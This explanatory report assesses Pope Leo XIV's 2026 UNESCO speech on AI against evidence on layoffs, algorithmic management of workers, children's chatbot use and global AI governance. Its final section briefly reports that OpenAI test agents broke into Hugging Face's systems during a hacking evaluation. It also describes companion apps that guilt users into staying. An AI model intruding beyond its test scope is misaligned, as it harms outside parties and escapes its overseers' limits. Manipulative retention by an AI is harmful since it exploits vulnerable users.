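The idea is less convincing as an account of people's motives. Women who end a pregnancy seldom say the child would have been unproductive, and supporters of assisted dying, which France had just legalised, speak of suffering and choice. Prenatal testing is a better example for Leo. In Denmark, where the health service offers screening to every pregnant woman, around 95% of those who learn that the child would have Down's syndrome end the pregnancy. But some of them may fear for the child's health or doubt their own strength, so the figure doesn't prove that they judged a life by its usefulness. AI plays little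 part in any of these decisions, and labour statistics can be used to test only what Leo said about workers.

### Do societies value people by their output?

Leo is objecting to people who think a worker matters less because his employer can replace him. Every employer has to judge work, and a restaurant owner who dismisses a cook for burning the food may still think him a fine man. Immanuel Kant wrote that a thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and has dignity if nothing can. The cook is still irreplaceable to his daughter even if the restaurant hires someone else to do his job.

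Public budgets are evidence against Leo's description. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions, and France spends more than 13%. Most of that money goes to people who have stopped working, and a society that valued people only by their output would have no reason to spend it. Leo could answer that a pensioner may have food and a warm flat but no visitors.

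Employers turn away people they expect to be less productive, but their expectations can be wrong. In a study published in 2018, Mason Ameri and colleagues sent American employers 6,016 applications for accounting jobs from invented candidates. Some cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome, which the researchers chose because neither was likely to make anyone worse at accounting. Employers expressed interest in these candidates 26% less often than in those whose letters mentioned no disability. A fair test of efficiency would have helped the disabled candidates, so prejudice can exclude people, as can the habit Leo criticised of judging them by efficiency.

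Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that people who doubt AI will bring mass layoffs think some employers also keep staff they could do without, for reasons that have little to do with output.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The number is small beside total employment. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) equates 15 million jobs with just over 9% of the total, which implies that about 165 million people have jobs. Even if all the layoffs were American, the comparison is as follows:

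- 208,000 out of 165 million is about 0.13%, or one worker in 800.
- Over the 42 months of the count, it comes to about 5,000 layoffs a month.
- American employers have recently laid off or dismissed about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so companies blamed AI for about three in every thousand.

The count could be too low because it includes only cuts that a company announced and explicitly blamed on AI. It misses firms that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. At that rate, a year's losses would still be less than one job in a thousand.

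It could also be too high, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Wilkins (2026) cautions in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* against blaming these layoffs only on automation, since there is still little evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive.

The number of job cuts blamed on AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 such announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable between those months, so the figures probably depend heavily on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain their cuts.

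Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that the money for people's roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves. Companies around the world are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026. If a publisher dismisses a good editor to pay for computing power, nobody has judged her unproductive. Leo's sentence doesn't describe her case well, but his demand that companies put the common good before profit applies to it.

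Other figures for the American economy are mixed. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Even when unemployment is low, workers can get a smaller share of the country's income, and in the United States their share has fallen over the past few decades. The fall began long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

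Layoffs may also be low because the economy is growing. Joseph Briggs, one of the Goldman economists, has found that companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If he is right, few layoffs during growth are weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession. Lichtenberg also reports, in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), that people who do lose their jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most.

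### Young people whom nobody hires

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company that, according to Fortune (2026), serves roughly one in six American workers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

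Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. If each had started with 100 young workers, the exposed occupations would now have 89 and the others 110. That difference is the 19% gap the economists report, up from 15% in July 2025. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers in the exposed ones lost their jobs.

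Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap among the young opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. The economists suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks but worse at what they learn from years on the job. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, so Francis's phrase "not yet useful" fits young workers better than Leo's "no longer productive".

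Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* notes that Chandar (2026) himself found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a government survey.

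Other researchers doubt the timing, as in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), and the Stanford economists accept that some of the differences began earlier. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a job market with little hiring or firing. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford economists reply that exposed young workers were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The gap then kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

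By contrast, a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found no effect of chatbot use on hours or earnings, and could rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They also concluded that firms adopting AI were not responsible for the fall in early-career jobs.

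The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves. The comparison could also miss some losses. If a restaurant starts translating its menus with a chatbot, a translation agency may hire fewer people even though the agency never adopted AI. The Danish results are good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on the pay of people who used them, but weaker evidence about people looking for a first job in 2026.

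Other research gives the Stanford findings some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. It also cites research showing that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from that of a weak job market.

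### Software that rates, schedules and dismisses workers

Leo's phrase "the criterion of efficiency" describes some workplaces almost literally. In 2019 the technology site The Verge published documents showing that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year for low productivity. Software tracked how fast employees worked and how long they paused, and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said supervisors could override it. This happened before ChatGPT, so generative AI did not introduce this way of judging workers.

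Such software is now common. The OECD published a survey in 2025 of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% on average in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most of the managers thought the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one worry about it, such as being unable to follow its logic or not knowing who was accountable for a bad decision.

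Shops use scheduling software to predict customer numbers and adjust staff hours at short notice. Joan Williams and colleagues tested an alternative in 28 stores of the American clothing chain Gap by giving staff at some of them steadier hours. Sales at those stores rose by about 7% compared with the others. Treating staff as a cost to adjust from day to day had apparently hurt sales, so a company that wants efficiency may have a business reason to treat them better.

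European Union law lets employers judge workers by their output but limits how far they can leave decisions about workers to software. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied this right to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

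The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Its main requirements are:

- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.
- The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and review it if the worker asks.
- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them.
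- Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations.
- If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary workplaces too. It bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes software for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. California requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks.

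The European rules address Leo's later worry about people confronting "a faceless entity" more than his complaint at UNESCO. They let a courier ask a human being for reasons, but that person can still dismiss him for being slow.

### The case that AI helps people

An economist could reply that efficiency allows societies to care for people who produce little. Pensions, hospitals and special schools depend on other people's output. If AI lets a country produce more with less work, it can afford more nurses and earlier retirement. On this view, the danger to the old and the sick is a poor economy, and slowing AI down makes their care harder to pay for.

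New technology has also created work that nobody foresaw. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. AI has already increased demand for builders and electricians. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction, more than the number of layoffs companies have blamed on AI.

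Lichtenberg warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the construction figure is an estimate and the work ends when the building is finished. The gains and losses also go to different people. A graphic designer in Ohio who loses her clients gets nothing from an electrician's new job in Louisiana. Leo is asking what happens to people like her, which the economist's count of jobs doesn't show.

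AI can also help less skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) explains that novices and less skilled workers gained much more than experienced ones, partly because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods. Such help could let a new agent improve enough to keep a job they might otherwise have lost for being too slow.

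Yet customer service is one of the fields where Goldman sees AI reducing employment. Both findings can be true, because a company whose novices work faster can handle more calls or hire fewer novices. The assistant helped people who already had the job, but the study does not show how many others the company would have hired without it.

AI can give some disabled people benefits much greater than a rise in productivity. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a 45-year-old man who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Surgeons placed electrodes in his brain, AI software turned the signals into words with about 97% accuracy, and a computer spoke them in a voice like his own. He used it to talk to his family and friends. This was only one patient, and few people can get such a device. But many blind people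 already use phone apps in which AI describes what is in front of the camera.

These cases are evidence against the view that AI only excludes people. They fit Leo's demand that technology serve the human person, and he had praised AI's medical uses the day before he flew to Paris. The economist's argument is weaker on who receives the gains. Higher output can pay for care only if a country chooses to spend the money that way. Workers' falling share of American income is a reason not to assume that everyone will benefit.

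### What employment figures can't settle

Even if AI doubled output and everyone kept a job, Leo would still object to people respecting one another only for what they produced. A man who worked hard all his life might find that his friends stopped calling once he fell ill. The unemployment rate would not change, because it excludes people too ill to look for work.

In a country where AI did most of the work, people without jobs could still have enough money, friends and a say in public life. They might miss their work, which Church teaching values for more than the wage, but nobody would have discarded them.

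Someone who believes that people matter only as much as they contribute could accept every figure from Goldman and Stanford without changing his mind. To try to persuade him, Leo would have to appeal to his moral beliefs, perhaps by asking whether he thought the same about his own mother in a nursing home or about himself as a baby.

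## What does the evidence say about AI and young people?

At UNESCO in Paris, Leo XIV asked that young people's vulnerability never become an opportunity for exploitation. At the Élysée he called for education in ethical discernment, which he thought people of every age need. Good evidence shows that some companies and individuals use AI to exploit children. The evidence that ordinary chatbots make young people lonelier or worse at thinking is much weaker, and researchers have done little to test whether lessons in moral judgement would change how teenagers use AI.

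### What exploitation could mean

Exploiting people means using their weakness for one's own gain. A company does this if it notices that lonely boys talk to its chatbot the longest and designs it to keep them talking. Nobody is exploiting a boy when a chatbot gives him the wrong date for the French Revolution, though the mistake does him a little harm.

Leo gave no examples at UNESCO, but his January message for World Communications Day suggests what he had in mind. In it, he said that chatbots are always available and excessively "affectionate", and can become "hidden architects of our emotional states" (Holy See, 2026). He thought this deceived vulnerable people most of all. He also said that people who replace friends with such systems lose the chance to learn to live with someone different from themselves.

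His description fits companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. In 2025 Reuters revealed that internal guidelines at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

Some companion apps also try to keep users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the app replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty. When the researchers tested such replies on American adults, some kept people talking up to 14 times as long as a neutral goodbye did. One of the apps never used these tactics, so the technology doesn't require them.

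Companies can also profit from what young people confide. A girl may tell a chatbot about her parents' divorce or her weight, and the company then has information she would not have given to a shop. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

The worst cases involve sexualised images. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in early 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had learned over the course of a year that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit fakes. Keeping children away from chatbots does not prevent this, because the victims may never have used AI themselves.

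### How many children use chatbots

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about media, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their use of technology. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, including more than a third of the nine-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

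The figure for nine-year-olds is less certain than the rest. If the sample was spread evenly across ages, it included about 135 nine-year-olds, for a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. "Have used" also includes children who have used a chatbot only once.

Nearly three-quarters of young people have used a chatbot by age 13, Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*. Most say they turn to chatbots for help with homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. She also reports a link between how young people use chatbots and their mental health.

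### Do AI companions make young people lonely?

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of them found the companion easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

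At least about four in five AI companion users in the Gallup survey had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had at least one, so even if the other 7% all used AI companions, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. Users' opinions of their AI companionship varied widely by country, with almost half in Australia rating it as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

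The Gallup researchers said that their findings can't show whether AI companions cause loneliness. There are at least three ways to explain the link:

- Companions make people lonely. A boy who talks to one every evening may stop calling his friends.
- Lonely people seek companions. A girl who has just moved to a new town may open the app because she knows nobody there.
- Something else causes both. A teenager with no adult to turn to may be lonelier and also more likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

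The survey lends some support to the third explanation. Young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friends, either in person or online. This remained true after the researchers accounted for age, gender, country, whether they lived in a town and how well they got on with their parents. More than one explanation could be true, even for the same person.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, so the two groups should have been about equally lonely at the start. After two weeks, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the fourteen-day group had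 gone back to AI.

The effect was small. The coefficient for loneliness was −0.10 at the end of the break and −0.16 two weeks later. If these are in standard deviations, as is common in psychology, loneliness fell on average by about a tenth to a sixth of the typical spread between people. Participants also knew they were taking a break, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

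Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. Without it, they asked other people for help. A student who can't solve an equation might message a classmate, and the two might then talk about something else. If the student asks AI instead, that conversation may not happen. This danger is different from the affectionate chatbots in Leo's message, and it would affect far more people. But Zhao and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users in general, so their results are weak evidence about a 13-year-old who uses a companion app.

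De Freitas, who studied the manipulative farewells, also ran experiments with colleagues in which talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Both results can be true, because a chat may cheer someone up for an evening even if the habit leaves less time for friends.

### What AI does to learning

Researchers at Stanford University reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Comparing pupils who chose to use AI with pupils who didn't can't show whether AI made the difference, because keen or struggling pupils may be more likely to choose it. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

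An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, shows how this can happen. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in one of three ways, including with an ordinary chatbot and with a tutoring program, and then took an exam without AI. The tutoring program used the same model as the chatbot, but withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare.

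| How pupils practised | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring program | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. They did better while they could use it, but worse after they lost access. This is some of the clearest support for the worry behind Leo's Élysée speech, that people who let AI think for them may get worse at thinking, although mathematics exercises are very different from moral judgement.

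The tutoring program avoided the harm but didn't raise exam scores. At Harvard, however, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more than twice as much, in less time, with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a well-taught class on the same material. They tested only two lessons, with students who were already very good at learning. Together, the studies give schools good reason to care about which AI system their pupils use and how, but not much reason to expect a large benefit.

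### School bans

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

The evidence is thin, which favours a ban for young children. Schools know how to teach ten-year-olds to write without AI, and nobody has shown that a chatbot reliably helps them, so a district loses little by waiting to introduce it. The case for a ban is weaker for a 17-year-old who will soon use AI at work or university, and whose teachers could show her how to use it and still do her own thinking.

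A school ban also doesn't stop pupils from using chatbots at home for homework or companionship. Research on phones suggests that this matters. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English secondary schools in 2025 and found that pupils at schools with strict phone rules had no better mental wellbeing and spent no less time on their phones overall than pupils at the other schools. New York previously blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 but dropped the ban about four months later, when the schools chancellor said the city had overlooked the technology's potential.

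The new bans could at least produce better evidence. New York's ban ends after middle school, so researchers could compare how pupils' work changes in the grades it covers and in the grades above.

### Age limits

An age limit can cover the hours when a child is at home. It also suits companion apps better than general chatbots, because a 12-year-old loses little by waiting for an AI companion but may lose something useful if she can't ask a chatbot how volcanoes work. In November 2025, Character.AI, a companion company that bereaved parents had sued, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

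The Common Sense survey shows that an age limit achieves little when a child can pass it by typing a false date of birth. Stricter checks require companies to collect more personal data, because they have to check every user to find out which ones are children. They do this by asking for identity documents, scanning faces or guessing ages from what people write. This conflicts with the aim of protecting children from companies that collect too much data. A law can reduce the risk by requiring companies to delete the data after the check.

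### Duties on companies

Lawmakers can instead regulate what companies build. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue.

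This approach comes closest to Leo's request because it places responsibility on those who profit rather than on the child. If the rule applies to every user, it can also help children who lie about their age. An honest company would lose nothing from a ban on messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, as shown by the app that never used them.

It is hard to write rules that separate warmth from manipulation. Excessive affection is harder to define in law than an explicit image, and a reminder every three hours is a weak safeguard because a teenager can talk for three hours before seeing one. Rules can also be too strict. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, he vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might keep minors from using chatbots altogether.

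### UNESCO's guidance and teaching judgement

In its 2023 guidance on generative AI in education, UNESCO asked governments to set a minimum age of 13 for using these tools in the classroom, protect pupils' data and train teachers. In 2024 it added a framework of 12 competencies for students, which covers human responsibility for AI and the ethics of using it as well as technical skills. Governments don't have to follow this advice, and a school with fifty pupils to a class may be unable to.

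The media literacy programme that Leo praised at UNESCO gives teachers free materials on how to judge information. He had already said in May that the Church must help plan and provide media, information and AI literacy in education systems.

Evidence from the United States suggests that practical lessons in checking online sources work. Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six such lessons with 499 high-school students in 2022. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging whether a website was trustworthy than students who had their usual classes.

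The discernment Leo asked for at the Élysée is harder to teach and to measure. In 1985 Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education and found that discussing moral dilemmas modestly improved people's reasoning, while ordinary humanities courses did not. But the studies used a written test of how people reason about invented cases, which doesn't measure how they behave, so a boy could score well and still use an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

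### How far this supports the Pope's concern

Leo's request at UNESCO doesn't depend on what AI does to the average teenager. Fake sexual images and apps that make users feel guilty for leaving would be wrong even if most young people did well with chatbots. The evidence that both exist is strong enough to justify acting now.

A broad restriction on ordinary chatbots needs more evidence, because it would take something useful from children whom nobody is exploiting. The evidence is weakest for children under 15. The Gallup survey did not include them, and the Common Sense survey measured how many use chatbots but could not show how chatbots affect them. Researchers could fill part of this gap by asking families who already use an AI companion to take a break from it at randomly chosen times, which would avoid giving a companion to any child for the study.

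## Who should govern AI, and was the speech an answer to Donald Trump?

Leo XIV spoke at UNESCO three days after Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejects international control of AI. There is no good evidence that Leo was replying to him. UNESCO had announced weeks earlier a visit about AI and global cooperation, and the passages reporters quoted do not ask for the kind of control Trump rejected. The two men do disagree about how far countries should govern AI together. Existing worldwide bodies can study AI and advise governments, but none can stop a company from releasing a model.

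### What Trump said at the United Nations

Trump spoke on Tuesday 22 September 2026, in the annual debate where national leaders set out their policies. Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* counts 5,230 words in the speech, which lasted just under 38 minutes. AI was one of many subjects, and The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists Iran first, then Ukraine.

He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* He also announced that artificial intelligence would now be "officially called super intelligence", but the leaders who spoke after him kept using the old name.

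Trump's main reason for rejecting international regulation of AI was economic. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as refusing to "stifle growth of something" that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, describes the policy as a race to become the undisputed world leader in AI.

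Trump also distrusted the people giving the warnings. He said that those who had once predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all". Borenstein traces the 12-year claim to a 2018 UN report, which described the danger of warming the planet by more than 1.5 degrees Celsius but did not predict that everyone would be dead by 2030.

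Trump conceded that every major new technology brings challenges, and said the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. He rejected control from outside the country but left room for some control at home, so the headline of Kovac (2026), *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, is broader than Trump's statement.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken less than an hour before Trump. Guterres said that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines". He asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, and proposed that governments set up a joint framework for managing them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also called for rules on AI before Trump spoke.

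The Security Council was due to discuss controls on AI the next day. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were going to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected. Trump was therefore responding to an argument already under way in New York, and nothing suggests that he was thinking of the Pope's trip.

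### What American officials said in 2025

Accounts of the American position sometimes mix up two years. Trump had also addressed the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, speaking for nearly an hour although the UN had asked for fifteen minutes, according to the American think tank CFR (2025). He proposed an AI system to check whether countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

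The firm refusal came a day later, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump's words in 2026 closely resemble Kratsios's, so the policy was a year old when Leo arrived in Paris. If Leo had American policy in mind at UNESCO, he could have been thinking of a position he had known about for months.

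### Was Leo replying?

The dates count against reading the speech as an answer to Trump. By 5 June the Holy See had scheduled the visit. Catholic Culture's *UNESCO leader hails Pope’s stance on AI, commitment to peace* reports that Khaled El-Enany, UNESCO's director-general, thanked Leo after their meeting that day for supporting multilateralism, and connected the Pope's encyclical with UNESCO's own work on AI. UNESCO also published themes of the September speech seven weeks before Leo gave it. Its August statement, quoted by Kathpress, said the visit's shared message was that human values must guide technological progress and that stronger global cooperation must support it.

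Leo could still have changed his text between Tuesday and Friday. The official Italian text has square brackets around the words thanking El-Enany for his welcoming speech, which suggests that Leo's staff wrote it before the ceremony and marked a phrase he might need to adjust. The brackets don't show whether the text existed before Trump spoke.

The wording doesn't settle the question either. Leo did not name Trump, the United States or the debate in New York in any passage that reporters quoted. But popes often criticise a policy without naming the politician behind it, so the omission is only weak evidence that he wasn't answering Trump.

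Leo may have been alluding to Trump when he complained that people had given machines the name of a human faculty, since Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence" three days earlier. But the Vatican had objected to the word "intelligence" before Leo became pope, and he would have had reason to repeat the objection whatever Trump said.

Looking back on the trip five days later, Leo XIV summed up his message as cooperation for the common good, which suggests a purpose other than answering Trump. Reporters at the event also explained the speech without reference to Trump. Stanciuc connects it with UNESCO's programme for the day and with the Élysée speech, while Arocho Esteves connects it with John Paul II's visit in 1980. A statement from a Vatican official or a late draft with new lines about international bodies would strengthen the case that Leo was answering Trump, but neither has appeared.

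The two speeches also overlap unexpectedly, because both men reject a world order that a few people impose on everyone else. Leo used the tower of Babel as his image when he attacked unity imposed through domination and globalisation without fraternity, and an American official could quote those lines against a "globalist scheme". Leo would disagree that the UN is an example, since he asked his audience to rebuild trust in international institutions. Trump expects such an order to come from the UN, while Leo also fears it from powerful countries and companies.

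Trump and Leo even both compare AI to the industrial revolution. Trump treats the size of the change as a reason not to hold it back, while Leo treats it as a reason to ask what the owners of the machines owe everyone else.

### What Leo asked governments to do

Leo made broad requests at UNESCO. He asked that technology serve people and not become an "instrument of domination", and that the international community protect the young. The passages that reporters quoted include no proposal for a treaty, a regulator or a limit on what companies may build.

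He also did not say who should act. "Our efforts in this domain", the phrase Stanciuc quotes, could mean UNESCO's programmes, national laws or the work of engineers. He did not explain how to decide whether a system had become an instrument of domination, so a government could agree with the speech without changing its policies.

Trump's officials could have accepted most of it too. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. He and Leo want much the same thing when it comes to protecting children from this kind of abuse. They disagree about international institutions, which Leo called for more plainly in October.

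His vagueness in September had some advantages. UNESCO can't regulate companies, and a detailed proposal would have divided an audience of governments that disagree about regulation. Leo had also been specific elsewhere, for instance in supporting a ban on autonomous weapons. But while Catholic Culture quotes him as saying that peace cannot come from "treaties alone", goodwill alone is arguably not enough either. A speech doesn't change the incentives of a company that gains by exploiting lonely teenagers.

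### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO already had a detailed text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. A group of 24 experts drafted it in 2020, and governments then negotiated it. UNESCO's 193 members at the time adopted it by acclamation in November 2021. The United States was not among them, because it had left at the end of 2018.

The text starts from human rights and human dignity, as Leo does. It sets out ten principles, including safety, privacy, fairness and human oversight, and then applies them to areas such as health, education and work. Some of its demands are quite definite:

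- Governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly.
- People should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.
- Responsibility must always lie with people or with legal bodies such as companies, and AI systems should not have legal personality.
- Governments should assess the effects of AI systems on human rights and give people a way to obtain a remedy for harm.

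Leo made almost the same point about legal personality five years later, in October. By then, 193 governments had already accepted it on paper, so his was not an unusual religious position.

The Recommendation doesn't bind them because, under UNESCO's constitution, only conventions are binding, and only on countries that ratify them. A recommendation can pass with a simple majority, while a convention needs two-thirds. Each government must submit a recommendation to its own authorities within a year and report on it later. UNESCO's members can adopt a treaty if they want one, as they did with the World Heritage Convention in 1972, but in 2021 they chose a recommendation instead.

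A government that breaks the Recommendation faces no penalty. China joined in adopting it and still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. But the text has some practical use. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments check whether their laws, data and staff are ready for AI. A small country that has never regulated software may find it easier to adapt an agreed text than to write its own.

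### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They review research and publish a report each year, but may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and other groups to discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027.

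The Assembly created both by consensus, but when it voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel can only publish science, but the United States saw it as a step towards international rules.

The day before Trump spoke, the panel published a short report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The report drew on an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. By Borenstein's summary, the panel warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

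That finding is more modest than the predictions Trump mocked. A warning about a small chance of disaster isn't refuted when the disaster doesn't happen, just as a year without a fire doesn't prove that a family wasted its money on insurance. But the panel's readers still have to decide how much to give up to reduce a small risk, and scientists can't make that decision for them.

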